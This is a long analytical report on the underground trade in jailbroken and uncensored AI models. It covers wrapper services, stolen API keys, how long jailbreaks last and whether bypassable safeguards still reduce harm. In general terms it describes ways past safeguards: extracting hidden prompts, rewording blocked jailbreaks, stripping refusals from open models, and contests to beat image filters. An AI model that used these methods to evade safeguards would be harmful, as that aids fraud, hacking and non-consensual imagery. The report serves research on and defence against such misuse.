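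Two other changes could account for some of the fall. Sellers may have moved to Telegram, which the study covers less well. Mainstream models also improved a great deal, so criminals who could jailbreak them had less reason to pay for a chatbot built on an older model. ReliaQuest reports that criminals now discuss "dark" models less often than mainstream and open-weight ones, and says that misusing an existing model is far more realistic for most criminals than building one.

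A customer who buys WormGPT or FraudGPT in 2026 is unlikely to get the product sold under that name in 2023. According to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*, one criminal chatbot that appeared on an underground forum in February 2025 was a wrapper around Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Sellers were using the name WormGPT again for products of this kind. The security company Rapid7 says FraudGPT has also moved from its own model towards simple wrappers around jailbroken commercial ones. Rapid7 describes most buyers as fraudsters who want help with phishing pages and scam scripts, and who rarely use FraudGPT to write complex malware.

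### Trim: from tutorial to product

In 2026, a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim went from giving away jailbreaks to offering a product in about three months. Maor (2026) describes the case in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, written for Cato Networks, a network security company. Trim's first post was a tutorial on getting Claude to write malware. Trim told readers where to buy a black-market Claude access key for $4 and presented the tutorial as a way for a newcomer to earn the forum's trust.

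Cato's report dates the tutorial to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March. Cato's report, as the original, would normally be the better source, but its statement that the product followed "nearly three months later" fits 31 March better.

The product, a scanner that checks websites for security weaknesses, appeared on 21 June. Trim advertised that it could scan a site and write a report in under ten minutes. One part used a jailbroken Claude model and another used a Chinese open-weight model, alongside 14 conventional scanning tools. A customer would need far less skill than a reader of the tutorial, because the software would choose the prompts.

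Trim offered the first 50 testers free access to the scanner and was looking for partners to help make money from it. Cato reports no independent test of how well the scanner worked and no paying customers, so the case doesn't show that anyone wanted to buy it. The evidence is weaker than Maor suggests in describing the scanner as commercially deployed and calling Trim's story a blueprint for the criminal underground. The case does show how quickly one person can package a jailbreak.

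It also shows that the jailbreak can be a small part of such a product. Security testers already used many of the scanning tools, and the access key cost about as much as a cup of coffee. Trim's contribution was to assemble the parts and keep them working together.

### Kriminal.ai: a shop with rented models

Kriminal.ai is a clearer example of a wrapper because its operators left the names of their suppliers in the website's code. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes a service on the open web that search engines could find. Its operators claimed that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". (An API is the connection through which one company's software uses another's.)

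ThreatDown's researchers read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The code listed xAI as the main source of answers, along with a company that passes requests to various other models and another that supplies web searches. Each name had a link beside it to the page where the operators could top up their credit. The site also offered a Claude model for long documents, but the code didn't show how the operators got access to it.

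The chatbot's own answers largely matched this account. When the researchers asked it to drop its persona, it identified itself as Grok 4 and revealed the jailbreak prompt that accompanied every request. ThreatDown rightly treats these answers as weaker evidence than the code, because a model can misidentify itself and the code listed versions of Grok 3.

Kriminal had a free tier and four paid ones:

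| Monthly price | Messages included | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| $12.99 | about 200 | 6.5 cents |
| $34.99 | about 600 | 5.8 cents |
| $59.99 | about 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| $99.00 | about 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Customers could also pay 10 cents for a single message to Grok or 15 cents for one to Claude. Dossiers on named people cost between 55 and 90 cents each. A buyer with a cryptocurrency wallet could choose a plan without speaking to anybody, and every subscriber to a plan got the same standard product.

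It is unclear whether many people chose a paid service. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools in the criminal AI market. On its homepage, Kriminal's operators claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or only about eight messages per user. At 10 cents each, those messages would have brought in $1,840. Subscriptions could have earned more, but the operators also had an incentive to inflate their figures.

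A wrapper like this can fail at many points, since its operators depend on other companies for models, hosting, searches and payments. ThreatDown argues that this makes it hard to close, because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. The payment company, for instance, doesn't know what a payment was for. But a single supplier can still damage the business. If xAI closed the account, most of the service would stop until the operators opened another account or switched models.

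### Resold and stolen accounts

Some sellers offer access to a model without a jailbreak, such as a discounted ordinary subscription or a stolen API key. Hughes and colleagues describe an active trade in accounts for the main chatbots. Some buyers had reached the usage limits on their own accounts and wanted a cheap upgrade. Others wanted help getting round a ban, as people on these forums had long done with social media accounts.

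Stolen access can be very cheap because someone else pays for the computing. Suppose, for illustration, that a month of heavy use costs $60 at the provider's normal prices. An honest reseller has to charge more than that to make a profit, but a thief can sell a stolen key for $4 and keep all of it because the key's owner gets the $60 bill. The owner will probably cancel the key on seeing the bill, so the buyer's access may last only a few weeks, or a few hours if the provider notices unusual activity first.

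Thieves now look for these keys deliberately. Security researchers at Check Point studied an operation called Bissa that collected configuration files, where programmers store passwords and keys. Its operators searched the files for keys to AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The researchers think the thieves probably meant to use the keys in later crimes, which would then be logged under the legitimate account holder's name. Bissa's operators also used Claude through the standard API, and the researchers found no sign of a jailbreak.

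Accounts are a highly standardized product, and using one takes no special skill. Continued supply depends on a steady flow of new accounts and on sellers who deliver them. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in obvious scams involving access to Claude, in which sellers took payment for accounts or upgrades that didn't exist. Fake sellers tend to gather where demand is strong, so the scams are also indirect evidence of demand for the model.

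A model can still refuse requests from someone who has an account, so some sellers supply both access and a way round the safeguards. The best-documented case is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that the network's members got into customers' AI service accounts using login details they had found exposed on public websites. They altered what the services would produce and resold the access, along with detailed instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

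Microsoft divides the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted them and sold access, often at several levels of service; and users, who made the images. Other kinds of cybercrime sold as a service divide the work in a similar way. Users needed neither an account nor the skill to get past a filter. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and two months later named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. This account comes from one side in a lawsuit, but Microsoft has better evidence than an outsider would because it could see its own customers' records.

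### Uncensored models

A user with an uncensored model needs neither a jailbreak nor an account with a provider. Hobbyists or small companies usually supply these models, putting them online for anyone to download. The model is free, but the user has to own or rent a computer powerful enough to run it. According to Trim's tutorial, a server big enough for a large model rented for $3 an hour.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to count such models on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing them. The site had about 700,000 language models, too many to install and test, so the researchers used developers' descriptions, which often name the older model and the training data used to make a new one. They linked 17,104 models in a family tree, started with 1,218 that they knew to be uncensored, and trained software to infer which of the others were. The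 software identified 11,598 uncensored models in total. The researchers tested 84 of these, chosen at random, and all were uncensored.

About three-quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies of other uncensored models, made to run on cheaper computers. The study also counts ordinary models that nobody had trained to refuse requests. The most downloaded was a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral, with more than 19 million downloads, most of which probably had nothing to do with crime.

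Removing refusals works well, though. In the researchers' tests, retraining raised the share of harmful requests that models answered from about 21% to 78%. A cheaper method, which disables the part of a model's internal activity that leads to refusals, raised the share from 13% to 68%.

To see whether criminals used these models, the researchers collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums. Thirty-two mentioned uncensored models, naming 61 in total. Twenty of these promoted applications built on the models. In the other 12, experienced users gave free instructions for setting up a private chatbot as an alternative to paying for WormGPT or FraudGPT, so anyone able to follow them has little reason to subscribe.

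The study identified 52 websites outside the forums that ran on uncensored models. Most of them (37) offered erotic role-play, and only 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. About 70% charged for at least some use, through subscriptions or credits. One of the role-play sites, Muah.AI, charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month and, according to its own Discord server, had more than 14,000 active users. The researchers found 183 accounts on that server whose owners said they had paid. There were probably more paying customers, but this is the only direct evidence of how many a site like this has.

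### Luciferus and other criminal services

Sellers on criminal forums have begun to present uncensored models as the dependable choice. Luciferus, the subject of Sophos' *Devil's advocate?*, appeared on the forum Exploit on 24 August 2026. Its seller advertised a chatbot with no moral restrictions and its own model with 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos could not verify the claim. Sophos' researchers thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

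The forum advert listed plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month. The service's website listed three plans with different names at $22, $34.75 and $47.14, about 37% less in each case. Sophos had no explanation. The seller may have been charging forum members more, or one of the price lists may have been out of date.

Sophos tested the cheapest plan with a single request for a simple program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. The chatbot supplied the code and an explanation in Russian, but the researchers didn't run the code, so the test doesn't show whether it worked. Sophos, which sells protection against malware, warned that services like this lower the barrier to crime, but one untested answer isn't enough evidence for that claim.

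The argument for using Luciferus instead of a jailbreak is that it is more likely to keep working. A provider can block a jailbreak on its own servers, but Alibaba can't control a copy of Qwen running on someone else's. The customer still depends on the seller, who could disappear with the subscription money.

A product called APEX AI also removes that dependence. According to the security company Trellix, the seller offers software that buyers install on their own computers, so a buyer's copy would keep working even if the seller disappeared. No provider would have a record of what the buyer did. But having to install and run the software removes some of the convenience that beginners pay for.

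Xanthorox, at $300 a month, is among the most expensive criminal chatbots. Its creator claims to have built the models and to run them on private servers, but Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* says nobody can verify the privacy part of that claim. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* treats one of the creator's demonstration videos as an advertising stunt, and adds that alarmist descriptions on security companies' blogs have also helped advertise the product. Making the product seem mysterious can help the seller charge more and security companies attract readers.

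The capability of these models matters more than who made them. Hughes and colleagues judged from the forum posts they read that offline models were slower and much less capable than the leading hosted ones. Risky Business, a security news outlet, disagreed in June 2026. It argued that an attacker who had used two hosted models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, could by then have automated the work just as well with a recent version of Qwen. Risky Business made this argument without trying it, but open models had improved a good deal since members wrote many of those posts. If Risky Business is right, uncensored models pass all three tests for anyone who can rent a server, and a wrapper can make them available to everyone else.

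### Whether the jailbreak is the commodity

The prices suggest that most customers are paying for access to a capable model. Jailbreaks are often free, and sellers who charged for the text alone in 2023 asked only a handful of forum tokens. Kriminal charges by the message. Stolen accounts sell without any jailbreak, and services such as Luciferus don't need one. Customers may not know or care whether the seller has jailbroken Grok or downloaded Qwen.

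A jailbreak is also hard to keep secret. Researchers studying Poe and FlowGPT extracted almost every hidden prompt they targeted, and ThreatDown got Kriminal's hidden prompt by asking for it. A seller can't charge much for a prompt that rivals can easily copy. It's much easier to charge for a working account, because sharing one uses up its limits faster and makes the provider more likely to notice it.

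Still, a jailbreak adds value when the best models refuse a request and the customer can't get past the refusal alone. A raw Claude key cost $4, while a month of Kriminal cost at least $12.99. The difference isn't simply the price of a jailbreak, because it also covers the website, the searches and the convenience, and the two products gave access to different amounts of computing. But a subscriber gets upkeep of the jailbreak, which a prompt copied off Reddit doesn't include, and this upkeep becomes more valuable as working jailbreaks become harder to find.

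Some buyers still prefer to hire a skilled person. Sophos found several well-known recruiters on criminal forums advertising for prompt engineers, people who are good at getting a model to do what they want. The recruiters would have little reason to look for a specialist if a standard product met their needs, so difficult work apparently still requires skill at prompting.

Other customers pay for a model's output rather than access to it. In 2023, a forum member offered to turn photographs of any woman into fake nude images for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Unlike someone who buys a jailbreak, the buyer only had to send a picture and never used the model, so only one person involved needed to know how to get round a refusal.

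Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track the prices of such services to judge how well safeguards work, since a harder jailbreak should make the service more expensive. Researchers could also estimate how much buyers pay for the jailbreak itself, rather than for access, by comparing what sellers charge in the same week for ordinary and jailbroken accounts on the same model. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

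## How long a jailbreak keeps working

Subscribers to a wrapper service pay partly for someone to replace jailbreaks that stop working, so the value of the service depends on how often that happens. Estimates of how long a jailbreak lasts range from a few days to most of a year. Much of the disagreement arises because people are timing different things. Four clocks matter:

- Time to first break: from the launch of a safeguard until somebody gets past it.
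- Time to publication: from the break until other people can read how to repeat it.
- Time to patch: from publication until the provider blocks the technique.
- Time to successor: from the patch until another working jailbreak becomes public.

Suppose a provider launches a safeguard on 1 June and a researcher gets past it that afternoon. The researcher shows a few friends, then posts the prompt on 11 June. The provider blocks it on 16 June, and nobody posts another that works until 6 July. Somebody who relied on public jailbreaks would have had a working one for only five of the first 35 days, even though it would be true to report that the safeguard was "broken within hours".

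Misuse at scale depends mainly on the last three clocks, because many people have to get the jailbreak while it still works. A safeguard that an expert breaks in six hours may lead to no misuse if the expert tells only the provider, while one that lasts six months could lead to a great deal if the jailbreak that breaks it then stays public and unpatched for a year.

The dates for Claude Fable 5 show how much the times to a jailbreak's discovery, publication and patching can differ. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government knew of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, so the first break took at most three days. By 30 June, within three weeks of the break, Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. But the technique was in a report to the authorities and apparently not posted publicly, and Anthropic had taken the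 model offline for everyone on 12 June. A dark-web user claimed to have posted a different jailbreak for Fable 5 on 10 June. If true, that jailbreak was found and published within about a day of the model's release.

### How often a working jailbreak is available

Say a public jailbreak lasts L days on average, and the next one takes G days to appear after it fails. Each cycle then lasts L + G days, and people have a working jailbreak for L of them:

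availability = L / (L + G)

Here L runs from publication to patch, so it leaves out any time when only the discoverer had the prompt.

As a hypothetical example, if each jailbreak works for 180 days and a successor appears 20 days after it stops working, availability is 180/200, or 90%. If each works for five days and the gap is 45 days, availability is 10%. But a short lifespan doesn't keep availability low if successors appear quickly. If each jailbreak works for nine days and the gap is one day, availability is again 90%, though users have to find a new prompt every ten days.

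Faster patching also makes less difference when jailbreaks last a long time. With a 20-day gap, halving the lifespan from 180 days to 90 lowers availability only from 90% to 82%. With a 45-day gap, halving it from 5 days to 2.5 lowers availability from 10% to about 5%.

The formula assumes that no successor appears until the old jailbreak has failed. In practice, several unrelated jailbreaks may be public at once. If there are three independent lines of jailbreaks, each working a quarter of the time, at least one works 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³).

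Availability measures only the opportunity to use a jailbreak. Exposure, the number of forbidden requests a model answers each day, can be estimated by multiplying availability by the number of people trying, the number of requests each person makes per day and the attack success rate. The table below uses assumed values of two requests per person per day and a 60% success rate.

| All figures invented | L (days) | G (days) | Availability | People | Answers per day |
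|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow patch | 180 | 20 | 90% | 10,000 | 10,800 |
| Fast patch, quick successor | 5 | 5 | 50% | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Fast patch, slow successor | 5 | 45 | 10% | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Same, but most people hear too late | 5 | 45 | 10% | 2,000 | 240 |
| Private jailbreak, never patched | – | – | 100% | 20 | 24 |

People are likely to hear about a jailbreak too late if it works only briefly. In 2023, prompts reached websites an average of 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a prompt that worked for five days would usually have failed before it got there. The private group gets the fewest answers in the table, but exposure doesn't measure harm, because those 20 people may be the ones most determined to commit a crime.

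### What worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues tested how well public jailbreaks kept working over most of 2023. They took five prompts from each of their 11 largest jailbreak families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two chosen at random. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's policy restricted, from malware and fraud to legal advice and political lobbying. The researchers asked every question five times with every prompt, producing 107,250 samples. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question, not if it just described the subject.

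On GPT-3.5, 15 of the 55 prompts had an attack success rate above 95%. Five of them also passed 95% on GPT-4, and the earliest of those five had been online for more than 240 days. This doesn't show that the prompt kept working for that long, because the tests used March 2023 versions of the models, which OpenAI had kept unchanged. A prompt could score 95% on those versions after it had stopped working on the latest one.

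They then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

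Almost nothing changed between the March and June versions, but on the November version the success rates of 39 of the 55 prompts (about 71%) fell below 10%. A prompt posted in early January that still worked in June but not in November lasted between five and ten months. The test can't narrow this range because it included no version from the months between June and November.

By November, a typical old jailbreak got an answer 10.3% of the time, while asking the question without one worked 41.6% of the time, mostly on milder subjects such as political lobbying. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of the blocked prompts. This suggests that OpenAI's unannounced safeguard targeted the jailbreak prompts, which would also explain why the success rate without a jailbreak hardly changed.

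Small changes in wording often made blocked prompts work again. When the researchers changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%. Changing 5% raised it to 77.8%, and changing 10% to 85.7%. The average prompt recovered less, to a success rate between 27% and 39% depending on how they reworded it. On average, they needed fewer than ten tries to improve on the blocked version, and fewer than four for the most effective prompts.

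A jailbreak's lifespan therefore depends on whether an edited prompt counts as the same jailbreak. If it does, the lifespan is long; otherwise, both the lifespan and the gap before the next working version are short. Availability is about the same either way for someone who can repair the prompt. If it fails after five days and takes an hour to repair, that person has a working version more than 99% of the time. A novice who has to wait two weeks for somebody else to post the new version has one only 26% of the time (5/19).

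Some writers seem to have revised their prompts when the model changed. The average length of new jailbreaks peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. The extra length may not have helped, since Shen and colleagues found no significant link between a prompt's length and its success.

Posting dates are a poor substitute for tests like these. One large family's last prompt dates from 7 December, a month after the November version came out. The earliest large family stopped spreading on 11 October, almost four weeks before that release, so the November version can't have been the cause. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may have ended that family.

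### Votes, and how fast a detector goes out of date

Votes on JailbreakChat also give evidence of how long jailbreaks keep working. Users could change a vote when a prompt stopped working, so Piet and colleagues treated net votes as a signal of a prompt's success over time. But votes can lag far behind a patch. If a prompt with 900 net votes stops working and ten users downvote it each day, its score will take 90 days to reach zero. People who have left the site won't change their votes either. Shen and colleagues report that the site stopped updating after May 2023, so later votes may reflect the decline of old prompts more than the arrival of new ones.

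Piet and colleagues used these votes to build a test of how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own guesses about which new prompts were jailbreaks. With the threshold set to wrongly flag one harmless request in 1,000, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that wasn't retrained. Weekly retraining with correct labels from people did no better. In the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

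Retraining frequency mattered more when the detector had started with only a week of labelled examples. At three false alarms per 1,000 harmless requests, the self-taught detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining. A detector given correct labels caught 99.6% even when it was retrained only every two months.

These results suggest that the public jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly, but the dataset probably makes the change look slower than it was. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks were simulated by picking one of just 76 prompts and adding a different harmful request each time, so the detector kept receiving the same wordings. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it. Real attackers would start rewording their prompts once the detector began blocking them.

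The researchers tested the detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreaks that weren't in the dataset, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the ones that had produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which checked whether a suspicious prompt would also get the model to answer other forbidden requests, caught 51% and 79%. A provider that retrains its detector only on past jailbreaks could therefore keep up for months and then miss most jailbreaks of a new kind.

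### Shorter lifespans since late 2024

Members of underground forums now describe much shorter lifespans. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, the jailbreaks they could still find for mainstream models after late 2024 usually worked for only "a week or a few days". In 2023, some had lasted five months or more. The comparison is rough because the paper summarises forum posts and didn't test any prompts, while Shen and colleagues tested prompts on saved versions of a model.

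Members also found working jailbreaks harder to come by, so the gap before a successor appears (G) has probably grown as jailbreaks' lifespan (L) has shrunk. Both changes reduce availability. The more elaborate jailbreaks that members described in 2026 also suggest lower availability, since a successor that needs extra software takes longer to build and fewer people can use it. But nobody has measured the gap. With a lifespan of five days, availability would be 50% if the gap were five days and 14% if it were 30.

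The forum members found some models easier to jailbreak. Many said DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, had lighter safeguards than the American ones. Others shared well-established jailbreaks for open-weight models that run offline, which the researchers describe as "frozen in time". Those jailbreaks can keep working for as long as anyone uses the model.

A jailbreak can keep working on the successor to the model it was written for. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that when the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, a public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked without any changes. Low-skill attackers succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The jailbreak was already public, so DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist it. In this case, the jailbreak kept working more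 because DeepSeek had not patched it than because its author was skilled.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with leading AI companies to test safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which have to keep producing accurate, harmful help over many exchanges. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies distinguishes these from one-off successes such as getting a model to say something toxic.

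The distinction matters for hacking. According to OpenAI's safety documentation for *GPT-5.6*, serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and has a separate trick for each that works 95% of the time. Without retries, the whole sequence would succeed only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). A universal jailbreak removes most of that difficulty.

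AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase.

The two times measure slightly different things, however. In those 10 minutes, the expert found and exploited a flaw that was already public, so the result mainly shows that the earlier system's provider hadn't patched it. For the later system, the expert had to invent a new jailbreak. Patching one well-known flaw could therefore explain some of the increase, even if inventing a new jailbreak had become no harder.

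Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended subjects. AISI usually found it much easier to jailbreak the same systems for other kinds of request, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

Later tests on hacking requests produced similar times. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so how long the patch took is unknown.

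AISI also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them before release, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones, so blocking them may have delayed the next jailbreak only briefly.

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions to measure the cost, rather than the time, of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that family, doesn't contradict AISI's, since OpenAI had blocked the attacks AISI reported and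 FAR.AI may not have found a new one.

### Public challenges and bounties

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a prototype safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. Over about a week, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a single universal jailbreak. The safeguard lasted about a week in calendar time, or thousands of hours in combined effort. AISI's figure of seven hours isn't directly comparable, because it counts only the time of an expert who succeeded, while the 3,700 hours also include the time of people who failed.

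AISI also used results from its public Agent Security Challenge to check whether more capable models are harder to attack. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attacks. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. Jailbreaks therefore won't necessarily stop working sooner as models become more capable.

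Jailbreak bounties were common by 2026. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 lists one for biological misuse, and Anthropic opened one for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned that summer. A bounty can lead to a patch without the jailbreak becoming public, so the number of rewards a company pays doesn't show how many jailbreaks are available to ordinary users.

The counts can also mix trivial and serious jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. 0DIN's count of 11 is consistent with that if each jailbreak unlocked only a particular kind of request.

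### Why expert tests and forum reports can disagree

AISI's testers have found a jailbreak for every system they have tested, while forum members complain that they can hardly find any. The testers are paid to spend hours looking for a jailbreak, and they measure how long it takes to find the first one. Most forum members wait for somebody else to publish a jailbreak and hope to use it before it is patched. An expert could break every new model on its first day without publishing a jailbreak that forum members could use.

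The two groups also want different things. AISI's seven-hour figure is for biological misuse, while forum members mostly want help with hacking, fraud or making money. Forum members may face weaker safeguards, but they have less skill and patience, and a provider can close their accounts.

Forum reports probably understate how long the best jailbreaks last. People have a good reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak while it works, and may post to ask for another once it fails. "A week or a few days" could therefore be accurate for jailbreaks on the forums, even if a few private ones last for months.

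The way people come across jailbreaks can also distort their estimates. If half of all jailbreaks lasted two days and half lasted 20, the average would be 11. Someone who visited a forum on a random day would be ten times as likely to find a 20-day jailbreak working as a two-day one, because it is there for longer. But that visitor would usually find it partway through those 20 days and might report that it lasted only a week.

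### The data that would settle it

To find how long a jailbreak typically lasts today, researchers would have to collect public jailbreaks as they appear and test each one daily on several providers' current hosted models, using the same forbidden requests each time. They should also send those requests without the jailbreak, and harmless requests with it, to distinguish a blocked prompt from a model that has become stricter or looser in general. Heavy testing might alert the provider and shorten the jailbreak's lifespan, so researchers would have to keep the number of requests small.

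Some jailbreaks would still be working when the study ended. If four out of ten still worked after 30 days, averaging only the other six would make the typical lifespan look too short. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who outlive a trial, and they use survival analysis, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers could follow them. Researchers studying jailbreaks could use the same method. They would also have to record when somebody posted a repaired version, because a jailbreak's lifespan alone doesn't show how much of the time a working version was available.

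Public data would still miss private jailbreaks. Providers could fill part of that gap by publishing when each jailbreak they discover first appeared in their logs, when they learned of it and when they blocked it. Calculating exposure also requires knowing how many people used a jailbreak and how often it succeeded, and only providers have that information.

Shen and colleagues planned to update JailbreakHub twice a year. That would have been often enough to follow prompts that lasted from January to June 2023, but most jailbreaks that last a week would appear and fail between updates.

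## Whether safeguards that can be bypassed still reduce harm

The UK AI Security Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, so a determined expert can probably get past any safeguard in use today. Safeguards can still reduce harm through friction, which is the time, money, skill and risk they add to misuse without making it impossible. A thief with bolt cutters can get through a cheap bicycle lock in seconds, but many people who might ride off on an unlocked bicycle wouldn't buy bolt cutters to steal a locked one.

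### Why a small cost might prevent a lot of misuse

Safeguards have clear benefits "even where they are fairly easily circumvented", according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. The study's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Getting past a safeguard costs something.
2. Most people who would misuse a model are casual and have little to gain.
3. Crime on a large scale depends on cheap inputs that keep working.
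4. So even a modest cost prevents much of the misuse.

Someone trying to bypass a safeguard may spend an evening looking for a jailbreak that still works, or lose their account when the provider notices. They may also fear being watched, since some forum members pointed out that police could use chatbots to monitor what people do.

The study gives good evidence that many offenders earn little. Some money-making schemes on the forums took a lot of copying, pasting and editing and brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. In 2026, members comparing their finances mentioned topping up their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs. One member, writing about AI-generated influencers in 2023, bet that if 5,000 people copied the idea, 4,995 would fail.

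An unreliable jailbreak can make a business like that not worth running. Suppose a scheme earns $300 a week for ten hours' work, or $30 an hour. If its jailbreak fails every week, and the operator loses three days' income and spends five extra hours finding another, the scheme earns about $171 for 15 hours' work. That is about $11 an hour, which might be less than an ordinary job pays. As more people copy a scheme, each tends to earn less, so a smaller loss of time or income is enough to make it unprofitable.

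The argument covers only requests that a model can recognise as harmful. Many of the schemes in the study involved e-books or filler text for websites, which a chatbot will write without a jailbreak. A fraudster's email can also look like an ordinary business letter.

Hughes and colleagues found little growth in AI-enabled hacking, but this is weak evidence that safeguards prevented such growth, since offenders already had ready-made scripts. Community members' complaints that working jailbreaks had become hard to find are better evidence, because they concern the safeguards directly.

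### Determined offenders and shared costs

The researchers concede that safeguards "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers". How much this matters depends on the share of harm those attackers cause.

Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a model if it never refused. An answer is worth $2 to 9,000 of them, $20 to another 900, and $2,000 to the remaining 100. A safeguard that costs $5 to get past stops the first 9,000 people, or 90%. If everyone would do the same amount of harm, it also prevents 90% of the harm. But if each person in the three groups would do 1, 10 and 1,000 units of harm respectively, the safeguard prevents only 9,000 units out of 118,000, or about 8%. Raising the cost to $50 would stop 99% of the people but still prevent only about 15% of the harm.

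Friction is therefore most useful against misuse in which each person does a similar, limited amount of damage. It is a poor defence against threats such as biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic.

A paid service also weakens friction by spreading the cost of a jailbreak over many customers. If an expert needs 50 hours to develop one and values the time at $100 an hour, it costs $5,000. A fraudster with $20 to gain wouldn't pay that, but 1,000 customers could cover it at $5 each. Some friction remains, because customers still have to find a seller, pay in cryptocurrency and risk getting nothing.

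Large operators can spread costs within their own businesses too. In 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in discussion of phone farms, which are collections of mobile phones that let one operator get round per-device limits. Buying 100 phones might make sense for someone with 10,000 fake accounts, but not for someone with one. Friction can therefore drive out small offenders while the biggest ones continue.

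### The contest to beat image filters

Sexual images made without the subject's consent are a useful test of the argument. Once a model will generate them, making one takes almost no skill, and each can hurt a different person. Much of the sharing happens on ordinary social media, where researchers can see it. Providers of these images regularly use accounts on several mainstream platforms, according to Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph*.

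In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift spread across X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* reports that the news site 404 Media found the same images in a Telegram group, where they had appeared a day earlier. The group existed to share abusive images of women, and its tools included a free image generator from Microsoft.

Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced the Swift images to the message board 4chan. For weeks, users there had held daily competitions to find words that would get past the filters on popular image generators, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says*. The generators included Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E. OpenAI told reporters that nobody had made the images with ChatGPT or through its API, according to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor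 Swift started with AI challenge*.

Microsoft strengthened Designer's safeguards after the reporting, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. By then the images of Swift had drawn millions of views, and X had to block searches for her name for a few days.

These people had to work to get around the filters. But Graphika described the activity as a kind of game, and for someone who enjoys beating a filter, the effort is part of the appeal. The filters may even have given them a reason to compete.

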